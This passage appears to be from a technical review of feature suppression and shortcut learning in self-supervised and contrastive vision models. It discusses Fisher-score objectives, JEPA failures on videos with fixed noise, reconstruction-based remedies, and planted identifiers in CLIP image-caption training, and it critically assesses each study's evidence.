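If both matrices are diagonal, with entries $w_j$ and $b_j$, the score $J$ is $\sum_j b_j/(w_j+\lambda)$. An output therefore adds more to $J$ when it varies a lot between images and little between views of the same image. The constant $\lambda > 0$ keeps the inverse defined, since $\Sigma_W$ is singular whenever there are more outputs than images in the batch.

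InfoNCE saturates once one feature identifies the positive, whereas a second feature adds its own term to the Fisher score however well the first one works. But the logarithm divides the gradient by the total score, so a feature with a very large term still reduces the gradient for learning others.

### Suppression as a readout error

Wu and colleagues define suppression by what a linear probe can recover. One first chooses some target features $h_1,\dots,h_q$, which must carry information about the image that a view came from. For an encoder $f$, the error on target $j$ is

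$$e_j(f) = \inf_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h_j(X) - a^\top(f(X)-\mathbb{E}f(X))\big)^2\Big],$$

where $X$ is a random view and $h_j$ has mean zero. The encoder suppresses features if any of these errors is above zero.

This definition is much easier to satisfy than Robinson and colleagues', which requires that no classifier of any kind can recover the feature. Suppose colour and shape are two independent features, $S_1$ and $S_2$, each equal to 1 or $-1$ with equal probability. An encoder with outputs $S_1$ and $S_1S_2$ contains the shape exactly, since multiplying the outputs gives $S_2$. But no weighted sum of the outputs predicts shape better than a constant would, so the encoder counts as suppressing shape. An encoder with even a tiny error also counts as suppressing shape, and nearly every trained network must have some error.

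### What the proofs assume

For a fixed encoder, the batch score approaches a limit as the batch grows, and if the encoder's outputs are bounded, the average error shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. Removing variation unrelated to the source image provably never lowers the limiting score, provided the encoder's outputs already differ enough between images.

The main theorem deals with suppression. For a feature with variance 1, let $m$ be the share of that variance that remains after averaging the feature over all views of each image. A feature that the augmentations never alter has $m=1$, while one that cropping often hides has a lower share. The theorem takes the $d$ uncorrelated features with the largest shares and makes three assumptions:

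- The $d$ outputs each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another.
- There is a gap between the smallest share among the chosen features and the largest share available outside them.
- The encoder, followed by a linear head, can produce the chosen features.

A linear probe can then recover all the chosen features exactly from any encoder with the highest possible score. For an encoder that scores lower, the readout error is at most proportional to the shortfall in score divided by the gap.

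The guarantee therefore protects the features that the augmentations disturb least. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they separately assume these features include the one needed later. They also show that VICReg selects the same features under the same conditions, so in this setting the protection is not specific to the Fisher score.

### A shortcut that augmentation never alters

Random bits planted in an image, or its overall colour when cropping is the only augmentation, have almost no within-image scatter. Such a feature contributes about $b/\lambda$ to the score, so a small $\lambda$ makes it very attractive. Let $\lambda=0.01$, and suppose colour and shape each have between-image scatter 1, while their within-image scatters are 0 and 0.2. An encoder with two outputs then has these options:

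| Two outputs | Score |
|---|---|
| Shape, shape | 4.9 |
| Colour, shape | 104.8 |
| Colour, colour | 200 |

Encoding colour twice scores higher than encoding colour and shape. Doubling the size of the colour outputs would raise the score to 800, still without any information about shape. Wu and colleagues note in their supplement that the score of perfectly aligned outputs can grow without bound, and that limiting the total variance does not prevent duplicates.

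The theorem's first assumption rules out copies, because a copy is perfectly correlated with the original, but no term in the loss enforces this assumption. VICReg, the older method, protects better against copies because its loss penalises correlated outputs.

Making the outputs uncorrelated does not guarantee that the encoder learns other features if the shortcut takes many values. Different functions of the same colour can be uncorrelated, and the augmentations leave all of them unchanged. A feature with $k$ values provides $k-1$ such functions, so eight random bits, with 256 values, provide 255, more than enough to fill a 128-dimensional embedding. If cropping sometimes hides every feature of the photograph itself, the highest-scoring encoder then represents only the bits. Wu and colleagues point out more generally that functions of one strong factor can compete with a weaker factor.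 In practice, shape may be easier for a network to learn than the more complicated functions of the bits, but that protection comes from the architecture and the optimiser.

Choosing negatives from the anchor's cluster makes the shortcut less useful whether or not the augmentations alter it. The Fisher criterion has no equivalent step, and Wu and colleagues did not test the criterion on a planted feature of this kind.

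### A simulation with noisy coordinates

Wu and colleagues simulated 10,000 points in 18 dimensions. The first two coordinates trace two C-shaped curves, one for each class, and the other 16 are random noise. The augmentation adds a little noise to every coordinate. After training a small encoder with ten outputs, they classified each point by its five nearest neighbours in the embedding. In a single run, accuracy was 85.3% with the Fisher loss and 58.0% with SimCLR's loss; guessing would give 50%.

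The test almost reverses the case where a strong shortcut hides a weak feature. The formulas for the data give the two informative coordinates variances of about 137 and 61, and each noise coordinate a variance of 5. The augmentation disturbs all of them equally, so the class features also have the highest Fisher scores. The simulation shows that many weak distractions can mislead SimCLR, but not that the Fisher loss resists a dominant one.

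Both encoders also lost information that was easy to read from the input. Checking whether the first coordinate is positive would classify about 91% of the points correctly.

### Twenty-four patients with leukaemia

The practical test concerns acute promyelocytic leukaemia (APL), a rare form of acute myeloid leukaemia that can cause fatal bleeding within days but responds well to prompt treatment. Genetic tests confirm APL but may take days, so doctors also look at white blood cells under a microscope.

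Wu and colleagues took ResNet-50 encoders pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further, without labels, on 10,298 white blood cell images. The images, which Tsutsui, Pang and Wen (2023) annotated in *WBCAtt*, cover the five main cell types in healthy people and so include no leukaemic cells. A linear probe for cell type made about six errors on 1,030 images with the Fisher loss, 16 with SimCLR and 12 with DINO, the best of the other methods.

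They then fine-tuned each encoder on 12,127 cells from 82 patients, 22 of whom had APL and 60 another acute myeloid leukaemia. The test group had 24 patients, 12 of each kind. The model gave every cell a probability of APL, and the average over a patient's cells decided the diagnosis. AUROC in the table is the chance that the model ranks a random APL patient above a random patient with another leukaemia:

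| Pretraining | Patients classified correctly | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None, random initial weights | 14 of 24 | 0.701 |
| SimSiam | 16 of 24 | 0.701 |
| SimCLR | 16 of 24 | 0.715 |
| DINO | 16 of 24 | 0.722 |
| BYOL | 16 of 24 | 0.729 |
| VICReg | 17 of 24 | 0.799 |
| Fisher | 18 of 24 | 0.826 |

The model trained with the Fisher loss classified two more patients correctly than SimCLR and one more than VICReg. A 95% confidence interval for 18 correct out of 24 runs from about 55% to 88%, which includes every other result in the table. Comparing the methods patient by patient doesn't establish a difference either. Even if SimCLR and the Fisher model disagreed on only two patients, two equally good methods would produce a split that one-sided half the time. Passing the usual 5% threshold would take at least six disagreements, all in favour of the same method. The AUROC of 0.826 has a standard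 error of about 0.09, three times the lead over VICReg.

A group of this size could expose a method that fails completely or confirm a very large advantage, but it can't rank these seven methods. If two methods made unrelated errors, a study would need about 460 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 67% and 75%. Wu and colleagues give no confidence intervals and call their evidence preliminary. The problem is common in medical imaging. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined classification papers from a leading conference, whose median test set had 500 images. For 86% of these papers, they estimated a probability above 5% that the method claimed to be better was not really better.

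Wu and colleagues also used the Adam optimiser for the Fisher loss but other optimisers and learning rates for the methods they compared it with. The model without pretraining on blood cells lacked the ImageNet weights as well, so its low score is weak evidence for the value of the blood cell images.

A network trained only with labels had already done slightly better on these patients. Sidhom, Siddarthan and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for diagnosis of acute promyelocytic leukemia*, collected the data and trained a network on all of a patient's cells together. Manescu, Narayanan and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of acute promyelocytic leukemia in peripheral blood and bone marrow*, report an AUROC of 0.86 for that network. Their own network reached at least 0.94 on the same collection, but that figure isn't comparable because their random splits mixed the two patient groups.

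The development data also contain a colour shortcut. Every patient from before 2018 had APL, and the stain on a blood smear changes colour slightly with age, so colour partly reveals the diagnosis. Sidhom and colleagues tried to block this by adding blurred copies of the cells as a third class, which forced the network to use fine structure as well as colour. Wu and colleagues describe no such step. The test patients all arrived in 2019 or later, whichever leukaemia they had, so a model that relied on the age of the stain would do worse on them. Some of the differences between the methods may come from how much each model learned to rely on stain colour during fine-tuning with labels, rather than from features the earlier training suppressed.

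## A fixed background in video, and objectives other than InfoNCE

BYOL, which has no negatives, lost planted features much as SimCLR did, so any objective that rewards agreement between views may cause the problem. Video offers a simple test, because successive frames can serve as views and anything that stays still gives the encoder an easy way to match them.

### A moving dot on a noisy background

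*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) uses generated videos of a dot moving around a unit square. Each video has 17 frames of 28 by 28 pixels. The model is a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts embeddings instead of pixels. An encoder embeds the first frame, and a second network, the predictor, uses that embedding and the dot's moves to predict the embedding of every later frame. Each predicted embedding forms a positive pair with the encoder's embedding of the same frame. There are no augmentations.

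Sobal and colleagues trained the model with SimCLR's loss, using frames from other videos as negatives, and separately with VICReg's loss. For comparison, they trained a model that reconstructs each frame's pixels from its predicted embedding. They trained each model on a million videos, then tested it with a linear probe for the dot's position in all 17 frames.

They then added distracting noise, either random pixel values or CIFAR-10 photographs. The noise either changed in every frame or stayed fixed throughout a video but differed between videos. For each type and level of noise, they tried 100 settings per method and trained the best one with three random seeds.

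Every method located the dot well when there was no noise or when the noise changed in every frame. With fixed noise, both JEPA losses failed, while reconstruction worked as long as the noise was no more than 1.5 times as bright as the dot. JEPA still worked on changing noise with settings chosen on noise-free videos, but reconstruction did much worse on changing random pixels until the researchers retuned it.

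The failure is easy to explain, because an encoder can minimise both losses by copying the noise. Suppose that each output of the encoder copies one pixel of normally distributed noise, and that the predictor returns its input unchanged. VICReg's loss then has three terms, all of them zero:

- The prediction error is zero because the noise is the same in every frame.
- The variance penalty is zero if the noise varies enough between videos.
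- The correlation penalty is zero, on average over many videos, because the noise pixels are independent.

InfoNCE also reaches its minimum in the limit of many negatives, because each positive pair agrees perfectly and normally distributed noise scaled to length one is spread evenly over the sphere. Wang and Isola's theorem requires only these two conditions.

An encoder that records the dot's position could also reach a low loss, because the predictor receives every move and could add it to the previous position. Both losses therefore allow either solution, much as InfoNCE allows an encoder to keep colour or shape in Robinson and colleagues' Proposition 1. The noise solution is simpler to learn because its predictor doesn't have to use the moves. With 784 noise pixels per frame and only 512 outputs, the noise can also fill the whole embedding.

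The usual safeguards against collapse don't exclude this solution. *LeJEPA* (2025) lists three kinds: negatives, teacher-student networks, and whitening, which makes the outputs uncorrelated and equally variable. It criticises them partly because some degenerate embeddings can still satisfy them. But embeddings that copy the noise vary in every dimension and differ from video to video, so they aren't degenerate, and even a perfect safeguard against collapse would allow them.

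### Three dots in one video

In a second test, Sobal and colleagues replaced the noise with two more dots. The model receives the moves of the first dot but not those of the second, which moves at random. The third dot stays still within each video, but its position differs between videos. Each dot has its own colour channel, so none covers another. A good encoder would record the first and third dots.

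The table gives the probe's typical error (the root mean square) as a fraction of the square's side. Inverse dynamics is a further method, which trains the encoder by predicting the move between two successive frames:

| Training | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
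| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Labels for the positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| None, random weights | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

Sobal and colleagues conclude that VICReg and SimCLR captured only the stationary dot. VICReg's encoder did worse on the controlled dot than an untrained one. SimCLR's result is less clear. The model trained with labels can't predict how the random dot moves, so its error of 0.180 is roughly the error of a prediction based only on a dot's starting point. SimCLR's error on both moving dots is close to that, so its encoder may have recorded their starting points while its predictor did not use the moves.

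Either way, replacing InfoNCE with a loss that has no negatives made the result worse. Reconstruction captured both dots it should have, because leaving out either one would raise its pixel error in every frame. Inverse dynamics missed the stationary dot, which doesn't help predict a move.

The researchers acknowledge that they used toy videos and that larger models might behave differently. But they suspect that a model trained on dashcam videos might represent slowly changing clouds instead of the traffic. As one remedy, they suggest training on the differences between frames, which cancels a fixed background but also discards any useful information in it.

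Another remedy, used by some earlier video methods, is to take negatives from other moments of the same clip. These negatives have the same background as the anchor, so the model can't use the background to tell them apart from it. VICReg has no negatives, so it would need something else to stop embeddings from staying constant over time, such as the extra constraint that Sobal and colleagues propose.

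### Which noise self-distillation removes

*How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) compares self-distillation, the approach BYOL uses, with masked autoencoding in deep linear networks. It finds that self-distillation is biased towards features with a high regression coefficient, which measures how well a feature's value in one view predicts its value in the other.

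A small calculation shows where such a bias can come from. Let a feature have the value $x$ in one view and $y$ in the other, both with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Its regression coefficient is $\rho = \mathbb{E}[xy]/\sigma^2$. The encoder multiplies the feature by a weight $w$, and the predictor multiplies the result by $v$. If the teacher is an exact copy of the encoder and gets no gradient, very small steps of gradient descent on the squared error between $vwx$ and $wy$ change the weights at the rates

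$$\dot w = \sigma^2\, v w\,(\rho - v), \qquad \dot v = \sigma^2\, w^2 (\rho - v).$$

It follows that $w\dot w = v\dot v$, so two weights that start out equal remain equal. They grow until $w = v = \rho$. Reconstruction has the target $y$ instead of $wy$, and its weights stop growing when $vw = \rho$, which gives $w = \sqrt{\rho}$. If the encoder has $L$ layers instead of one, the same argument gives an overall strength of $\rho^L$ for self-distillation and $\rho^{L/(L+1)}$ for reconstruction:

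| Regression coefficient | Self-distillation, 1 layer | Reconstruction, 1 layer | Self-distillation, 3 layers | Reconstruction, 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.001 | 0.18 |

Self-distillation weakens features that carry over poorly between views, and depth strengthens the effect. Noise that changes in every frame has a coefficient of zero, so the encoder learns to ignore it. Fixed noise has a coefficient of 1, which makes it one of the most favoured features. This bias explains why JEPA copes with changing noise but fails with fixed noise. It also fits BYOL's failure on RandBit's shared bits.

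The calculation treats each feature separately and ignores the list of moves, from which the controlled dot can in principle be predicted. A linear probe can scale a weakly encoded feature back up, so the feature is lost only if noise obscures it or other features take up all the outputs.

### Zero-flow encoders

Wang and colleagues made SimCLR fail with random corner patches, which act much like a fixed background because both views of an image share them. The researchers' own objective requires an embedding to keep everything its view reveals about the other view. An embedding that encodes only the patch can't satisfy this objective, because the photograph around the patch also reveals a lot about the other view.

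Turning the requirement into a loss requires checking whether two distributions are the same. One can draw an image $X$ from the first and, independently, an image $X'$ from the second, and average them pixel by pixel. If the distributions are the same, then for any given blend the two images are equally likely to have been drawn in either order, so the average difference $X' - X$ is zero for every blend. Wang and colleagues proved the converse under a mild condition, so a zero average for every blend means that the distributions are identical. They call this the zero-flow criterion because the average difference is the midpoint velocity of a rectified flow, a generative model that gradually turns samples of one distribution into samples of another.

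To test an embedding, let $X$ be a random image that could be the partner of the second view, and $X'$ a random image that could be the partner of any view with the same embedding as the second. Suppose the encoder has kept only the patch, and the second view shows a polar bear. Then $X$ is another view of that bear, while $X'$ could be any photograph with the same patch. If a pixel has an average brightness of 0.7 in $X$ and 0.5 in $X'$, then $X' - X$ at that pixel averages $-0.2$ over all blends, so it can't be zero for every blend.

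During training, one network learns to predict these differences, and the loss penalises the encoder when the predicted difference at the midpoint isn't zero. The embedding must have far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels, because otherwise the encoder could meet the criterion by copying the whole view.

The patches had almost no effect on the zero-flow encoder's linear-probe accuracy, which went from 16.1% without patches to 16.6% with them on TinyImageNet, and from 6.2% to 7.0% on ImageNet. SimCLR's accuracy on TinyImageNet fell from 31.1% to 0.5%, which is chance for 200 classes. Wang and colleagues also trained decoders to turn embeddings back into images. Both encoders' embeddings contained the patch, but only the zero-flow embedding also contained much of the photograph.

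On clean images, however, SimCLR was about twice as accurate on both datasets. The test also used mild augmentations (flips and crops covering at least 80% of the image), so the patch nearly always appeared in both views. SimCLR's usual crops can be far smaller and would often cut out the patch.

The zero-flow encoder's resistance may depend on the size of the patch. The loss measures differences in pixels, and the patch covered only a ninth of the image. If the embedding is too small to hold everything, the encoder can reduce the loss most by recording whatever affects the most pixels. A watermark spread across the whole image would be a harder test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an extra network. They also acknowledge that their loss enforces the criterion only at sampled blends, which they justify by its success in experiments.

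### Adding a reconstruction task to the contrastive loss

Li and colleagues kept the contrastive loss and added a second task that requires the embedding to retain the input. Their method, predictive contrastive learning (PCL), hides three to five rectangles in each image and trains a decoder to restore the original from the encoder's output, a task called inpainting. With $M(x)$ for the masked image, $E$ for the encoder and $D$ for the decoder, the loss is

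$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + \lambda\,\big\lVert D(E(M(x))) - x\big\rVert ,$$

with $\lambda = 10$. Training begins with a warm-up phase of inpainting alone, and afterwards engineers discard the decoder.

Li and colleagues tested PCL on the images that combine a handwritten digit with a photograph. Its contrastive part follows MoCo:

| Training | Digit | Background object |
|---|---|---|
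| MoCo | 15.7% | 48.5% |
| MoCo, masking as an extra augmentation | 15.2% | 48.4% |
| Inpainting alone | 84.7% | 35.0% |
| PCL | 88.3% | 46.5% |
| PCL without the warm-up | 24.9% | 47.8% |
| PCL with autoencoding instead of inpainting | 65.6% | 42.9% |
| PCL with colourisation instead of inpainting | 63.9% | 47.0% |
| PCL with jigsaw puzzles instead of inpainting | 16.1% | 47.7% |

PCL recovered the digit and lost only two points on the background. Using masking as an ordinary augmentation didn't help, so the gain comes from having to restore the image. The jigsaw task, in which the encoder puts shuffled patches in order, didn't help either, because the encoder can solve it using the background alone. A second task therefore helps only if the encoder needs the suppressed feature to solve it.

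The warm-up result is harder to reconcile with the researchers' explanation. They argue that an encoder that ignores the digit has a high reconstruction loss, so training should move it away from that solution. Yet the encoder mostly failed to learn the digit when they trained with both losses from the start, and learned it reliably only when they trained on inpainting first. As with the multistage encoders that started from earlier weights, the order of training made a large difference even though the final loss was the same.

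The weight of the second task, $\lambda$, also affects accuracy. Digit accuracy was 48.6% at $\lambda = 1$, 69.8% at $\lambda = 5$ and about 88% for $\lambda$ between 10 and 100. At $\lambda = 1{,}000$, inpainting dominated, and accuracy on the background fell to 40.5%.

PCL also helped with ordinary photographs, especially when the augmentations were weak. On ImageNet with the full set of augmentations, PCL and MoCo both scored about 71%. Without colour distortion, MoCo fell to 60.4% and PCL to 65.9%, so the second task prevented about half of MoCo's drop.

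FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, shows suppression among features that nobody planted:

| Training | Age | Gender | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 43.9% | 78.1% | 61.7% |
| BYOL | 44.3% | 78.6% | 62.3% |
| Inpainting alone | 46.3% | 83.6% | 52.9% |
| PCL | 50.0% | 87.2% | 61.2% |
| Labels for ethnicity only | 42.1% | 76.8% | 69.4% |
| Labels for all three | 54.8% | 91.9% | 68.8% |

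On age and gender, SimCLR and BYOL did only slightly better than a network trained solely to recognise ethnicity. BYOL uses no negatives, but its results were almost the same as SimCLR's, as they were on the digits. PCL closed more than half of the remaining gap to full supervision on both attributes.

In another test, Li and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a small network to locate joints in pictures of people. PCL found 65.1% of the joints, compared with 61.4% for both MoCo and BYOL. When they fine-tuned the whole encoder with labels, the scores were 87.8% and 87.2%. Fine-tuning also shrank the differences on digits and faces, so suppression matters most when the encoder stays frozen.

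### When agreement or reconstruction keeps the useful features

Reconstruction doesn't always keep the useful features. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) works out when each approach succeeds with linear encoders. In its model, an input has $k$ useful features and some irrelevant ones, and the encoder has exactly $k$ outputs, so an irrelevant feature can take the place of a useful one. Joint embedding here means matching two views while keeping the outputs uncorrelated and equally large, much as VICReg does. Reconstruction means restoring the original input from one altered view.

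A linear model trained with labels learns to ignore the irrelevant features once it has enough data, whatever the augmentations. Unlimited data may not be enough for a model trained without labels, because the augmentations may also have to disturb these features by a minimum amount.

The reason is that each approach ranks the features and keeps the top $k$. Let $V$ be a feature's variance across inputs and $D$ the variance of the disturbance that the augmentations add to it. The solutions that Van Assel and colleagues derive amount to ranking features by these scores:

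$$\text{joint embedding: } \frac{V}{V+D}, \qquad \text{reconstruction: } \frac{V^2}{V+D}.$$

In joint embedding, a feature's priority depends only on the share of its variation that survives augmentation. In reconstruction, it depends on that share multiplied by the feature's variance, so features that account for much of the input take priority.

Suppose that the useful features have variance 1 and that the augmentations disturb them with variance 0.2. Both scores are then about 0.83. The table shows how strongly the augmentations must disturb an irrelevant feature to push its score below that. It gives the strength as a multiple of the feature's own standard deviation:

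| Variance of the irrelevant feature | Disturbance needed, joint embedding | Disturbance needed, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.45 | None |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.95 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 10.9 |

Reconstruction is safer when irrelevant features are weak, and joint embedding is safer when they are strong. Van Assel and colleagues recommend joint embedding for most real data, where irrelevant features such as backgrounds tend to be strong. This advice depends on augmentations that disturb those features.

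The moving-dot videos have no such augmentations, so nothing disturbs the fixed noise, and its joint-embedding score is 1, the highest possible, however faint the noise is. Its reconstruction score equals its variance, so reconstruction should fail only when the noise is strong. This matches the results of Sobal and colleagues, although their networks weren't linear and also received the dot's moves.

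Van Assel and colleagues also compared deep networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with pixelation, random noise or blur added to the images. From the mildest to the most severe corruption, a masked autoencoder lost 25.1% of its accuracy on average, while BYOL lost 12.4% and DINO, another self-distillation method, lost 10.5%. Under pixelation, the autoencoder's accuracy fell from 64.9% to 46.8% and BYOL's from 66.7% to 58.7%.

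This seems to contradict the moving-dot experiment, where reconstruction coped better with noise. The difference may come from the augmentations, since cropping, resizing and blurring probably disturb fine noise and pixelation. BYOL also used a ResNet, while the other two used vision transformers, but DINO's result shows that architecture alone doesn't explain the difference.

### Shortcuts in a masked autoencoder

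Texture is an obvious candidate for a shortcut in reconstruction. It covers much of a photograph, and a network that has to fill in hidden patches needs it. Fu, Dong and Meng (2025), in *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning*, trained a masked autoencoder on 100 ImageNet classes and tested it every 200 epochs with linear probes. They used ordinary test images and stylised versions, in which a program had replaced the texture and colours with those of another picture:

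| Epochs | Ordinary images | Stylised images |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 56.7% | 7.8% |
| 600 | 65.6% | 11.9% |
| 1,000 | 69.3% | 13.2% |
| 1,400 | 70.5% | 13.0% |
| 1,600 | 70.3% | 12.6% |

Accuracy on stylised images peaked at 1,000 epochs and then declined, while accuracy on ordinary images rose until 1,400. Fu and colleagues conclude that the encoder gradually came to rely on texture instead of features that generalise.

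The decline is only 0.7 points, and it comes from a single training run. Fu and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on stylised images, and its accuracy eventually fell by 1.4 points on stylised images and 1.2 on ordinary ones. Some of the decline may therefore come from training too long rather than from a growing reliance on texture. The large gap between the two columns is partly due to stylised images being hard to classify in any case, since even the autoencoder trained on them reached only 27.6%. That is still about twice the accuracy of the autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs, so the ordinary encoder does depend on the original textures and colours.

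Simply training on stylised images creates a new problem. If the autoencoder has to restore a stylised image from a masked copy of itself, it can learn to reproduce the new texture without representing the object. Fu and colleagues' remedy, called HyGDL, combines reconstruction with self-distillation:

1. A program makes a stylised copy of each photograph, using a randomly chosen style image.
2. The encoder learns to give the stylised copy the same embedding as a slowly changing teacher gives the original.
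3. The average of the two embeddings defines a content direction. The part of an embedding that lies along this direction counts as content, and the remainder, at right angles to it, counts as style.
4. A decoder receives the encoder's output for a masked photograph together with a style vector. It has to rebuild the original from the original's style, and the stylised copy from the copy's style.

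The decoder gets the texture from the style vector, so the encoder's output for the masked photograph doesn't need to contain as much of it. The main version uses two content directions instead of one.

Fu and colleagues tested HyGDL on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes of object. They trained on three of these domains and tested on the fourth. HyGDL's average accuracy was 58.1%, compared with 50.1% for SimCLRv2, 28.5% for BYOL and 52.7% for a masked autoencoder with stylised training images. The results don't include a plain masked autoencoder, so they don't show how much HyGDL improves on ordinary reconstruction. Methods that started from ImageNet training did better, reaching up to 71.4%.

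The style images appear to have come from PACS's own paintings, so the painting domain wasn't entirely new at test time. Without that domain, HyGDL's lead over SimCLR shrinks from 8.1 to 6.8 points. Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of style images. In the version with one content direction, it fell from 56.9% with paintings to about 50% with photographs or cartoons.

Both parts of the method improve accuracy, which was 37.7% without the reconstruction of the original and 51.8% without self-distillation. Using a contrastive loss instead of self-distillation gave 52.5%, hardly better than removing self-distillation. Training took about 40% more computing time than a masked autoencoder and four times the memory.

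On DomainNet, a larger collection with six domains, HyGDL's advantage over SimCLR depended on the training images. When trained on paintings, photographs and sketches and tested on clip art, infographics and quick line drawings, HyGDL scored 29.3% and SimCLR 23.1%. When the training and test domains were swapped, HyGDL scored 26.1% and SimCLR 28.6%. Fu and colleagues attribute the second result to the quick line drawings, which are mostly empty and give a network little to learn from when it fills in hidden patches.

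## Identifiers planted in image-caption pairs

In models such as CLIP, which learn to match photographs with their captions, the second view is text. The negatives for a photograph are the other captions in the batch, and the negatives for a caption are the other photographs. The information the two views share depends mostly on what the caption's writer chose to mention.

Two people captioning the same photograph rarely mention the same things. Bleeker and colleagues give the example of a photograph with the captions "a couple of boats and a red car" and "a couple of boats and car on a street". Both include the boats and the car, but the first adds the car's colour and the second adds the street. A good image embedding would contain all of these details, because someone might later search for any of them.

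Bleeker and colleagues argue that contrastive training can't produce such an embedding. Let $S$ be the information about the image that both captions give, $C_A$ the information that only caption A gives, and $C_B$ the information that only caption B gives. An embedding that serves both captions must contain $S + C_A + C_B$. An embedding that keeps only what helps to match caption A contains $S + C_A$, which is less whenever caption B adds anything.

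The weak point of their proof is the assumption that training fits the embedding to a single caption. In practice, training uses each caption of a photograph in turn, and the image encoder has no information about which one comes next. If it dropped the street, caption B would be harder to match every time it came up. Minimizing the average loss therefore somewhat favors keeping what each caption adds, so the argument needs support from experiments.

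### Six digits on the photograph and in the caption

The researchers gave every photograph a six-digit number. They overlaid the number on the top of the photograph as MNIST digits and added it to the end of each of its captions. The caption of one baseball photograph, for example, ends in "1 0 1 9 9 2". They overlaid the digits after any augmentation, so cropping couldn't remove them. A program picked a new handwritten version of each digit every time, so only the number itself linked a photograph to its caption.

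They used two collections with five captions per photograph: Flickr30k (31,000 photographs) and MS-COCO (123,287). They fine-tuned a version of CLIP that OpenAI had trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and they trained a much smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. They used the InfoNCE loss for both models.

The test was retrieval, which means finding the right caption for a photograph and the right photograph for a caption. Recall at $k$ is the share of searches that return a correct match among the first $k$ results. The recall sum adds up recall at 1, 5 and 10 in both directions, so a perfect model scores 600. When the test pairs also had identifiers, both models scored perfectly. The table gives their recall sums on test pairs without identifiers:

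| Model and dataset | Trained without identifiers | Trained with identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 |

VSE++ fell to chance, which is about 3.2 on Flickr30k's 1,000 test photographs and 0.6 on MS-COCO's 5,000. CLIP kept some of its ability but did worse than before fine-tuning, so a few epochs of training on the identifiers had damaged its existing features.

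When Bleeker and colleagues put identifiers only on the photographs or only in the captions, where they can't help with matching, CLIP's scores didn't fall. So the identifiers weren't simply hiding the photographs or confusing the text encoder. VSE++'s scores fell slightly with identifiers only in the captions, mainly on MS-COCO.

Bleeker and colleagues also replaced the unique numbers with random ones of up to 13 bits, as Chen, Luo and Li had done with RandBit. Each model did worse on ordinary test pairs as the number of bits rose. With zero bits, where every pair has the same number, CLIP's scores didn't change.

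A retrieval score of zero is weaker evidence of suppression than a failed linear probe. Retrieval compares the final embeddings directly, so it can fail even if those embeddings, or an earlier layer, still contain information about the scene. Bleeker and colleagues conclude that VSE++ learned only the identifiers. The scores show that its similarities no longer reflect the content of the photograph, but the researchers didn't probe the model for remaining information about it.

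### Do ordinary captions contain such shortcuts?

Bleeker and colleagues conclude that models trained with InfoNCE learn only the minimal, easily detected information that a photograph shares with its captions. Their experiment supports this for identifiers. All five captions still described the scene after the identifiers were added, but VSE++ did not use even the parts they had in common.

However, the experiment gives little evidence about whether models learn details such as the street or the red car. All five captions of a photograph have the same number, so the identifier competes with the whole description, and the test does not separate shared details from those that only one caption mentions. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how much a model learns about these single-caption details, and suggest giving each caption its own identifier in future work. Models trained on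 ordinary pairs did well at retrieval, so the same loss does make them learn about the scene when there is no identifier.

Something close to a planted identifier does occur on the web, where captions often repeat words printed in the image, such as the title on a book cover. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, looked for such repetition in LAION-2B, a collection of two billion image-text pairs. Just over half the images contained text, and a third contained at least one word of their own caption. The researchers then trained CLIP models from scratch on different subsets of three million pairs. These are the results for models with a ResNet-50 image encoder, tested without further training:

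| Training pairs | ImageNet | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 20.4% | 25.6% |
| No text in the image | 22.8% | 28.2% |
| Text in the image, but no caption words | 19.3% | 24.7% |
| At least 30% of caption words in the image | 3.1% | 13.7% |
| All caption words in the image | 1.2% | 10.2% |

Text in the image did little harm unless the caption repeated it. This comparison isolates suppression less well than the one with planted digits. A caption that only repeats a book's title may not describe the picture, so part of the drop comes from missing information rather than suppression.

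Reading text in images also helps with some tasks. Lin and colleagues trained another image-text model, BLIP, only on images that contained text. On a test whose captions refer to text in the image, it found the right photograph 70.1% of the time, compared with 56.3% after training on a random selection of images. On MS-COCO, it scored 42.9%, compared with 48.9% after training on the random selection.

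Long captions allow a different shortcut because they tend to begin with a sentence that summarizes the picture. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) tested Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on paragraph-length captions. Deleting the first sentence lowered its accuracy at finding the right photograph by 17.1 points. Any model would lose some accuracy without the summary, which contains much of the information, but swapping the first and fourth sentences removes nothing and still lowered accuracy by 9.7 points.

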